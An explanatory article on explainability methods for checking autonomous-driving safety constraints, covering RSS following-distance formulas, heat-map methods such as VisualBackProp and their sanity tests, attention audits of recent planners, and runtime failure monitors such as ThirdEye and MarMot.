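# Explainability Methods for Verifying Safety Constraints in Autonomous Driving

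## Safety constraints and the two kinds of explanation

Explainability methods for autonomous driving are techniques for finding out why the learned software in a self-driving car produced a particular output, or how that software behaves in general. Developers, regulators and accident investigators want such explanations for several reasons, one of which is to verify that the car keeps to its safety constraints. These are conditions on the car's behaviour that must hold in every situation where it is approved to drive itself, such as keeping a minimum distance from the car ahead. How far an explanation helps to verify a constraint depends on the software's design and on how much of its behaviour the explanation covers.

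### Modular and end-to-end driving software

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of modules, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and other sensors supply raw data. A localisation module combines the data with a map to locate the car. A perception module detects other road users and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. A planning module uses all this to generate a path, which a control layer turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

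The modules pass each other quantities that a person can read. If the car stops too close to a lorry, an engineer can look up the distance that the perception module reported and see whether the mistake arose there or in a later module. The drawback is that early errors pass from module to module and accumulate, according to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024).

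An end-to-end model is one neural network that maps sensor data directly to steering or to a planned path. Developers train the whole network at once on the final driving output. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to the release note, which appears in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, a single network replaces more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout," Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on a demonstration drive that InsideEVs reported. On the same drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5 percent of human drivers actually stop at stop signs.

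An engineer could have searched the code of version 11 for the rule about stop signs, but version 12 has no such rule. The code of a neural network specifies how to multiply and add numbers, and the behaviour comes from the weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Two networks can have identical code while one stays 56 metres behind the car ahead and the other stays five metres behind. Modular systems have the same problem wherever a module is a neural network, as perception modules usually are.

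Few current end-to-end systems map pixels directly to steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many influential designs keep intermediate structure, such as an overhead map of the scene or a grid of occupied space. These designs count as end-to-end because training couples that structure to the final plan. The foundation model that Tsui (2026) outlines in *ML at Waymo* takes in camera, lidar and radar data and outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users.

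Waymo, the robotaxi company, also does not rely on the learned driver alone. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths the driving model generates, and Waymo (2026) justifies this layer by citing the "black box" risk of pure end-to-end designs. But Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so someone still has to verify that it catches what it should.

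### A constraint covers every situation

A safety constraint is a statement about a whole set of situations. The set is the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which the developer designed the driving system. Write $O$ for that domain and $C(s)$ for "the car behaves as required in situation $s$". The constraint is then

$$\forall s \in O:\; C(s),$$

which reads "for every situation $s$ in $O$, $C(s)$ holds". A single situation in which the car misbehaves makes it false.

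The rule about following distance has an exact form in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with two cars in a single lane and imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up in the meantime, and then it brakes, though less hard. A gap is safe if the cars still do not touch. The smallest safe gap is

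$$d_{\min} = \max\{0,\; D_r - D_f\}, \qquad D_r = \rho v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where

- $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car;
- $\rho$ is the response time of the rear car;
- $a$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- $b_r$ is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards;
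- $b_f$ is the hardest braking the model allows for in the front car;
- $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the distances that the rear and the front car cover before they stop, and $\max$ picks the larger of the two values in braces.

For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 s, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers $20 \times 1 = 20$ m, plus $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$ m from speeding up, and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs another $22^2 / (2 \times 4) = 60.5$ m to stop. The front car meanwhile needs $20^2 / (2 \times 8) = 25$ m to stop. The minimum gap is therefore $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ m.

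The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. With a response time of half a second, the same cars need only about 40 m. If the front car could stop instantly, $b_f$ would be infinite, $D_f$ would be zero, and the gap would grow to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that driving on this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

RSS constrains the rear car's response to an unsafe gap, because the driver in front may brake at any moment and no car can guarantee the gap itself. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car may accelerate by no more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake by at least $b_r$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always follows this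 rule never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only after the gap has fallen below $d_{\min}$, and $d_{\min}$ is defined so that the prescribed response prevents contact each time. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than $b_f$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states corresponding safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

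Such a proof applies to any car that follows the rule, but whether a particular car follows it depends partly on learned software. In a modular system, a programmer can write the formula as a check on the planner's output. But the speeds and the gap in the formula come from the perception module, so if that module misses the car in front, the check lacks the values it needs. An end-to-end model may have no internal number that represents the gap.

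Test driving alone does not settle it either. Suppose a car has a small probability $p$ of an accident in each hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a test of $1/p$ hours still has at least an $e^{-2}$ chance, or about 13.5 percent, of passing without an accident. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers want cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Tsui reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. That is enough to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, and Tsui reports that the comparison favours Waymo, but it is less than 1 percent of 30 billion.

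### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why a model produced a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation summarises how a model behaves over many or all inputs. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), a talk from the car-parts supplier Valeo, gives a driving example of each.

The local explanation starts from a single camera image, from which a driving model predicts that the car cannot move into the left lane. A method called OCTET generates a slightly altered image that flips the prediction. The difference between the two images is the explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, and it applies to that street at that moment.

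For the global explanation, a method called GIFT collects many such pairs of images from a model that classifies whether the car can turn right. A vision-language model describes the differences in words, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate factors, such as dense traffic in the left lane or a wet road. GIFT then runs an intervention test, editing each factor into or out of images and measuring how much the classification changes. Traffic in the left lane had an effect a little under half the maximum, which was a real flaw in the classifier because that traffic should not affect a right turn. None of 20 participants without explanations noticed the flaw, while 65 percent of the 20 who saw counterfactual images did, as did everyone given the GIFT explanations. The groups were small and the experiment tested only one flaw in one classifier, so these percentages are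 not general detection rates.

An explanation of either kind can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output, regardless of how plausible it sounds. For example, a car might brake behind a lorry while its screen reads "slowing for the lorry ahead". If a shadow on the road triggered the braking, and the car would have braked even with the lorry edited out of the camera image, then the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

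Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) found little assurance of faithfulness in the work they surveyed for *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. In much of that work, people watch recorded driving and write down what they suppose the reason for each action was, and researchers then train an explanation model on those sentences. This training rewards the model for giving reasons a human observer would give, but does not by itself ensure that those reasons reflect the computation that moved the car.

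Fidelity is a narrower notion that applies to surrogates, simpler models that researchers train to imitate a complex one so that they can read or verify the simpler model instead. It is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the original. Suppose a decision tree imitates a network that controls following distance, and the two agree on whether to brake in 970 of 1,000 recorded situations. The tree's fidelity is 97 percent, but the 30 disagreements could be in the situations with the shortest gaps. A surrogate with high fidelity can also be unfaithful, since the tree might reach the same answers from the brake lights of the car ahead while the network relies on that car's apparent size.

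### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) separates post-hoc explanations, which a tool computes after the model has produced its output, from ante-hoc explanations, which come directly from how the model represents information. For example, a heat map showing how much each region of an image influenced a trained network's output is post-hoc. Post-hoc tools work on almost any model and usually need only the model, its input and its output.

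A planner that searches through a small tree of named manoeuvres, such as following or overtaking, is readable by design. The search tree that produces the decision is also the explanation, so the two cannot diverge. The drawback is that engineers have to define the manoeuvres, which takes a good deal of knowledge about driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues also observe that a system made only of transparent parts can still be too large for an auditor to trace.

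Some models fall between the two kinds because they drive and generate an explanation in the same run. Zablocki lists driving models with built-in language explanations as easy to interpret but not faithful, so their explanations may not deserve more trust than those from an outside tool.

### What developers and investigators use explanations for

During development, explanations help engineers find faults before a car reaches the road, as with the right-turn classifier. In another project in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues, researchers trained a surrogate model to predict a camera-based object detector's performance from information about the surroundings. They then computed attributions, which measure how much each feature of the surroundings contributed to the prediction. Engineers can use these to identify the conditions in which the detector is likely to miss something.

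A monitor can use explanations to raise an alarm while the car is driving. One monitor for traffic-sign recognition computes a heat map for each sign and measures its distance from a stored heat map typical of that kind of sign. A large distance suggests that the recognition rests on the wrong part of the image. Passengers can also use explanations to catch errors. Atakishiyev and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. They argue that a dashboard message giving 85 mph as the reason would have let a passenger notice the error and intervene. This assumes that the passenger is paying attention and has enough time to act. Time is also short for a software monitor, because it has to share the car's computer with the driving system.

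After a crash, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it happen. In a survey of 296 people, 97 percent expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. With no witness, a stored log of the car's actions and their explanations may be the main evidence of what the software registered and when. The log is useful only to the extent that its explanations are faithful.

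Kuznietsov and colleagues divide the field more finely. They searched three databases in September 2023 for work on explanation, driving, and safety or trust, and sorted the resulting 84 publications into five uses.

| Use | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving component is itself readable |
| Interpretable surrogate models | A readable model imitates an opaque one in order to explain it |
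| Interpretable monitoring | A readable model checks the output of an opaque one |
| Auxiliary explanations | The model yields extra information, often a heat map, about how it reached its output |
| Interpretable safety validation | A readable method generates dangerous behaviour by other road users, for testing before release |

The balance of local and global explanations varies widely across these uses. Kuznietsov and colleagues list 35 works under auxiliary explanations, of which 32 are local. They list 22 under interpretable design, of which 14 are at least partly global, but none of the 22 concerns an end-to-end model. Atakishiyev and colleagues looked only at end-to-end driving and knew of only one global method for explaining a trained model. The review barely covers models that drive and reason in language, most of which appeared after its search.

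Most explanations of end-to-end driving in the review are thus local and auxiliary. Many are attention maps, which show how heavily a network weights different parts of its input. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that these maps can look right without being faithful, and that researchers have usually evaluated them only superficially.

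## PilotNet: heat maps of what steers the car

PilotNet was a neural network from the chip maker NVIDIA that turned images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. It is now outdated, as it handled one image at a time and controlled only the steering. *TuringPAI* (2026) describes a driving model from the Chinese car maker XPeng that uses images from seven cameras and plans a path 12 times a second. PilotNet still matters here because its developers drew heat maps of what influenced the steering and then tested those maps experimentally.

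*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on video frames, each paired with the human driver's steering at that moment. Steering was written as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, so the value is zero on a straight road and grows as the bend tightens. The developers added images that simulated a car off-centre or pointing the wrong way, together with the steering that would bring it back to the middle of the lane.

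PilotNet had nine layers: one that normalised the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations, which are large where the filter's pattern occurs. The fully connected layers combined the last feature maps into the steering value. Engineers wrote no rules about lane lines, but in road tests PilotNet kept its lane with and without painted markings.

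### How VisualBackProp draws the map

The heat maps came from a method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, designed as a debugging tool for steering networks. It relies on a difference between early and late layers. Early feature maps are sharp but full of detail that has no bearing on the output. Late ones contain mostly relevant information but are very coarse. In one of the networks in the paper, a camera image of 640 by 135 pixels shrinks to a single row of 17 cells by the last convolutional layer. VisualBackProp combines the two as follows:

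1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps from every convolutional layer.
2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
3. Scale up the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the map in the layer below, meaning the next one towards the image.
4. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
5. Scale up the product, multiply it by the averaged map of the next layer down, and repeat until the result is as large as the image.
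6. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a lane line and a stripe of a pedestrian crossing both produce an activation of 0.9 in an early layer. If a deeper layer responds to the lane line with 0.8 and to the stripe with 0, the products are 0.72 and 0, and the stripe disappears from the map. PilotNet's maps left out a nearly horizontal crossing line while highlighting lane lines and the bases of other cars. They also highlighted parked cars on a street without markings and the grass at the edge of another road.

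The method has a closed form. For a pixel $X$ with brightness $\gamma(X)$, the value in the map is

$$\phi(X) = c\,\gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e,$$

where $P$ runs over all paths of connections from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, $a_e$ is the activation at the end of connection $e$, and $c$ is a constant. Bojarski and colleagues also define an exact contribution, in which each factor includes the weight of the connection, and argue that the two are close when the filters are small. Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer. The fully connected layers, which turn features into steering, play no part in the map, so its link to the steering needs a separate test.

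VisualBackProp's main advantage was speed. On a GeForce GTX 970M, a laptop graphics chip, it took an average of 2.0 milliseconds per map. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons that produced it, took 24.6 milliseconds. These timings come from steering networks trained on public recordings from the education company Udacity, not from PilotNet. The researchers judged by eye that the two methods gave very similar maps, and noted that there was no standard measure of map quality.

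### Moving only the highlighted pixels

For the test on PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues divided each camera image into two parts. The first contained every pixel whose heat map value exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around those pixels. The second contained the rest of the image. They added the margin because neurons in deep layers respond to wide areas of the image, and they chose its width by trial and error.

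They then shifted only the highlighted part of the image, only the background, or the whole image by a range of distances to the left and right. They fed the shifted images to PilotNet and recorded the median change in $1/r$ over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted part changed the steering in proportion to the distance, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

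This experiment is good evidence that the highlighted regions drove the steering in those images, because it altered the images and measured the steering itself, which the formula for the map leaves out. However, a median can hide individual images in which the background mattered a great deal. The researchers also did not shift regions of the same size chosen in another way, such as with a simple edge detector, so the experiment does not show how much this particular method of highlighting contributed.

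The result does little to show whether the car stays in its lane. A network that turned the wheel only half as far as each bend required could also respond strongly to the lane lines and weakly to the background, and it would still leave the road. The 200 images also don't cover the rain, roadworks and worn markings elsewhere in an operational design domain. The experiment measured only which parts of the image caused the response, but an engineer verifying lane keeping needs to know that the response is correct in every such situation.

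### Other heat maps and the randomisation tests

Most other heat maps belong to one of three families:

- **Gradients.** These maps show how much the output $S$ would change if each pixel $x$ changed slightly, which is the derivative $\partial S/\partial x$. Integrated Gradients adds up such derivatives while the image fades in from a blank one, and Guided Backprop discards negative values on the way back through the network.
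- **Grad-CAM.** This method weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, then adds the maps together. The result is coarse, so some researchers multiply it by a Guided Backprop map to get Guided Grad-CAM.
- **Random masking.** The best-known version, RISE, hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the output high. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), on cameras that monitor the driver's eyes, gives the formula as $\frac{1}{K\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x \odot M_k)\,M_k$, where $M_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ masks and $f$ is the model's output on the masked image.

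A heat map can highlight sensible things without reflecting what the network has learned, so it is a mistake to trust one on that basis, as people tend to do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map by replacing the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when those weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

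The positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients map soon lost all correlation with the original map, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a viewer could easily miss the difference. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and again found that Guided Backprop highlighted plausible parts of the image. Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. This is a particular problem for driving because lane lines and the outlines of cars are strong edges, so a map could highlight them even if it didn't depend on the driving model.

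Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, but part of the result is predictable from its algorithm. Randomising PilotNet's three fully connected layers would make the steering meaningless but leave the heat map unchanged, because the map uses only the convolutional layers. The shift experiment would reveal the fault because it measures steering.

The strength of the randomisation tests is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained and a random network may both respond to it because there is nothing else there. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. On this evidence, Guided Backprop's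 original failure is not a sufficient reason to reject it. But the paper concedes that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, except in artificial tasks like these.

Other tests of heat maps have problems too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. Tests without retraining need less computation, but their results depend on choices such as what replaces the deleted pixels. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), the common measures often disagree about which method is best, and a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore serious methods on some of them. The survey attributes much of this to the altered images, which differ from anything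 the network saw in training. The same criticism applies to PilotNet's shifted images, in which lane lines move sideways while the background stays still.

Faithfulness also depends on the network being explained. *Smaller is Better* (2025) examined traffic-sign classifiers using a masking test designed to keep the altered images realistic. Pruning the networks (removing some of their connections) made gradient maps more faithful.

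### Causal confusion

Even a faithful map can be hard to interpret, because a network trained to imitate people may rely on something that only accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to brake from recordings of a human driver. The input images for both show the road, but the first network's images also show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the first fails when driving because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking.

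A faithful heat map would reveal the problem in this case because it would highlight the dashboard and not the pedestrian. It would be less useful when the misleading information is not in the image. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one driving network received overhead images and the car's recent positions, while the other received only the images.

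| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out human driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the human driver better but drove worse. This is probably because a driver's next action usually resembles the last one, so copying the past works well on recordings. PilotNet received single images with no history, so it could not take this particular shortcut. A developer who used a heat map to check a network with access to history could see the lane clearly highlighted and miss the copying.

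*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. One example it lists is the "inertia problem", in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It notes that, apart from repeatedly asking an expert for the right action, no remedy for one such case has been shown to work for another. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame feedback, in which the network's small errors lead it into situations that the recordings do not contain. Under either explanation, a low error on recorded driving does not reliably predict how the network will behave on the road.

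*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) measured this effect in SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, by removing other road users one at a time and recording how much the planned path changed. The audit had flagged 150 road users as spurious, meaning that the plan should not depend on them. Their average influence was 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 that did matter. Masking the flagged road users removed the plan's dependence on them and left its response to the others almost unchanged.

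### Tests on recent driving models

Many current driving models, unlike PilotNet, are transformers, a type of network built around attention. Researchers often explain them with a different kind of heat map, the attention map, which takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes its attention weights. The most thorough recent test suggests that these weights are a poor indicator of what influences the driving.

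In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted one object at a time and recomputed the plan. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 m on average. Smaller changes could arise just from listing the same objects in a different order. They then checked whether the attention weights picked out the relevant objects. The table gives their results for one common attention score, which sums the weights across the whole network.

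| Road | Relevant objects found, one in scene | Relevant objects found, two in scene | Flagged objects that were relevant, one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane each way, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane each way, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter threshold for flagging than the other two, so no single setting achieves all of these figures. Attention tended to focus on the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from training, since PlanT 2.0 imitates a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. In one junction scene, attention highlighted a vehicle leaving the junction and missed the one crossing the car's path, so an engineer checking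 a rule about giving way would have looked at the wrong vehicle.

Attention may indicate roughly which area a planner relies on, even when it doesn't identify which road users change the plan. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that a strip along the car's route made up 2.19 percent of its planner's internal grid but received 12.89 percent of the attention on that grid. As a check, the researchers replaced selected features with an average value, recomputed the path, and found that the plan did depend on a small set of cells along the route.

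In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects from real camera images to test Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that produces both text and a planned path. They took 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, used an image generator to replace one object at a time with a plausible background, and compared the planned paths. Reassuringly, removing a red traffic light shifted the path by 0.76 m on average, compared with 0.23 m for a green one. Oddly, the most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket.

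These rankings should be treated with caution. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only about 40 percent of the top three objects stayed in the top three. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but some of the instability may be noise. They also gave the model a single still image from the front camera and blanked out the other cameras, which is not how it normally runs. As they point out, removing one object at a time can also hide an object's influence. If a pedestrian and two red lights all require a stop, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model responds to all three.

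Many developers still do not run such tests. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model …*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) present Grad-CAM maps as evidence of sound reasoning, citing earlier sanity checks that Grad-CAM passed, and assess the maps by eye. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) does compute a score, the share of attention that falls on traffic objects. But this score measures whether a map looks sensible, so it would count PlanT 2.0's attention to the vehicle ahead as a success.

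Heat maps built specifically for modern planners have been slow to compute. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide the images from six cameras into small regions and search for those that are enough to reproduce the planned path and whose removal changes it most. On three end-to-end planners, their maps beat RISE in tests that add or delete regions in order of importance, partly because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. Statistics computed from the maps also carried some information about which planned paths would end in a collision. A single map took about 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the planner, because the search has to run the planner many times.

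## ThirdEye: heat maps used as a failure alarm

Engineers usually study heat maps after a drive, but a runtime monitor needs a number that software can compare with a threshold while the car is moving. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reduces each heat map to such a number. It monitors DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network similar to PilotNet. Stocco and colleagues expected the maps to change when the network was about to fail. In their example, the map from normal driving is brightest along the two edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

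### From a heat map to an alarm

ThirdEye starts from a gradient map of the steering $f(x)$ for each camera image $x$. Such maps can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. A method called SmoothGrad evens them out by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their maps:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_i),$$

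where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$. ThirdEye uses 20 copies, so each map requires 20 runs of the network and 20 gradient calculations. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the map to one score:

- the average brightness of all its pixels;
- the average change in brightness since the previous map;
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each map to two numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from maps of normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar maps badly.

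The average brightness doesn't depend on where the map is bright, so it would stay the same if all the brightness moved from the lane markings to the sky. The same is true of the change score as its formula is written, because increases in some pixels cancel decreases in others. Only the reconstruction error responds directly to this kind of shift. The justification for the average score is also odd, because Stocco and colleagues expected maps to become fainter before a failure, yet the alarm goes off when the score is high.

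ThirdEye takes the highest or the mean score in each one-second window, to allow for single odd frames. It then fits a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving and places the threshold $\gamma$ at the 95th percentile, so that

$$\Pr(\text{score} \le \gamma \mid \text{normal driving}) = 0.95.$$

This requires no examples of failures, which is useful because nobody can collect a representative set in advance. But 5 percent of normal windows will trigger an alarm, or about 180 false alarms per hour of normal driving at one window per second.

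### The test in the simulator

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in Udacity's driving simulator, where the car cruises at 30 mph and a failure means leaving the track. The driving network, DAVE-2, was trained in sunshine. It drove 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or darkness, sometimes in combination. Another 20 laps were sunny but used faulty versions of the network, such as one trained with wrong steering labels on some images. The 71 laps produced 349 failures, two-thirds of them from the faulty networks.

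The best results came from using the highest change score or the highest reconstruction error in each window. The change score caught 98 percent of failures three seconds ahead, and 99 percent on average across warning times of one to three seconds. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 44 percent.

The paper compares ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images themselves. SelfOracle caught 86 percent of failures with a precision of 31 percent. It was weaker on the faulty networks, where it caught 74 percent of failures and ThirdEye caught all of them. This makes sense, because camera images of a sunny road look normal until the car is already leaving it.

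However, ThirdEye's perfect score on faulty networks may overstate its ability to predict failures. Both the alarm threshold and the false alarm count came from laps driven by the healthy network. A faulty network could produce unusual heat maps for the whole lap, and the alarm would then precede every failure without predicting when it would happen. Stocco and colleagues note that the faulty networks show relatively high uncertainty all the time.

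### The 2024 retest

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared ThirdEye with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Tonella and Stocco had both worked on ThirdEye. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If they disagree about the steering for an image, the uncertainty is high. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it many times with a random selection of its neurons switched off each time.

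The main measure in both papers is the $F_3$ score, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of failures that the monitor caught:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}.$$

The F3 score gives recall much more weight than precision, on the grounds that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. On a scale of 0 to 100, a monitor that never gives a false alarm but misses half of all failures scores 53, the same as one that catches every failure but gives nine false alarms for every correct one.

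| Monitor | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 | 2.5 ms | not reported |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 13.6 ms | 0.64 GB |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 105 times slower than ensembles | 7.3 GB |

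These scores are averages over several conditions, so the $F_3$ column can't be calculated exactly from the two columns before it. Each monitor used its best threshold, which was still the 95th percentile for ThirdEye but the 99.9th for the ensembles. At the 99.9th percentile, a monitor should raise about four false alarms an hour in normal driving, compared with 180 at the 95th.

The retest also reversed the order of ThirdEye and SelfOracle, as their $F_3$ scores show.

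| Cause of failure | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 80 | 33 | 66 | 92 |
| Milder weather | 80 | 69 | 47 | 76 |
| Faulty network | 96 | 69 | 84 | 57 |
| Average | 85 | 57 | 66 | 75 |

Grewal and colleagues attribute the shift to the evaluation window. The earlier test used a fixed window of 15 frames, but the recordings came from computers with different frame rates, so 15 frames did not always last one second. The retest used each recording's actual frame rate. It also covered 265 failures instead of 349 and used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle. Such choices nearly tripled SelfOracle's score in extreme conditions, so neither set of figures reliably predicts how these monitors would perform on a road. ThirdEye still had an advantage on faulty networks in the retest, though the doubt about its threshold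 remains.

The timings come from a desktop computer's processor, without its graphics card. A graphics card might narrow the gap by processing ThirdEye's 20 noisy copies together, although it could speed up an ensemble too. The ratio of 105 also depends on ensemble size, since 50 networks took seven times as long as five. Even so, the result counts against the original argument for ThirdEye. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues wrote that uncertainty measures might need too much computation for real-time use. The memory figures probably reflect the software as much as the methods, because a single DAVE-2 network is only 4.7 MB.

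### MarMot and the cost of heat maps

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, had already criticised ThirdEye's cost, though without running it. They point out that each map requires several runs of the driving network, which may be too much for the small computers in some vehicles. Their own monitor, MarMot, needs one extra run. It mirrors the camera image and checks whether the steering is mirrored too. If $s$ is the steering angle for the original image and $s'$ the angle for the mirrored one, the score is

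$$u = |{-s} - s'|.$$

For example, a network that steers 4 degrees left on the original image should steer 4 degrees right on its mirror image. If it steers only 1 degree right, the score is 3. Other versions of MarMot darken or blur the image, add noise, or change its contrast, and the steering should stay almost the same.

On recordings from the ThirdEye study, the contrast version caught 88 percent of the failures caused by faulty networks, and the mirror version caught 54 percent of those caused by weather and light. SelfOracle caught 79 percent of the network failures and 100 percent of the weather and light failures. An ensemble of ten networks caught 22 and 26 percent respectively, far less than the ensembles in the later retest.

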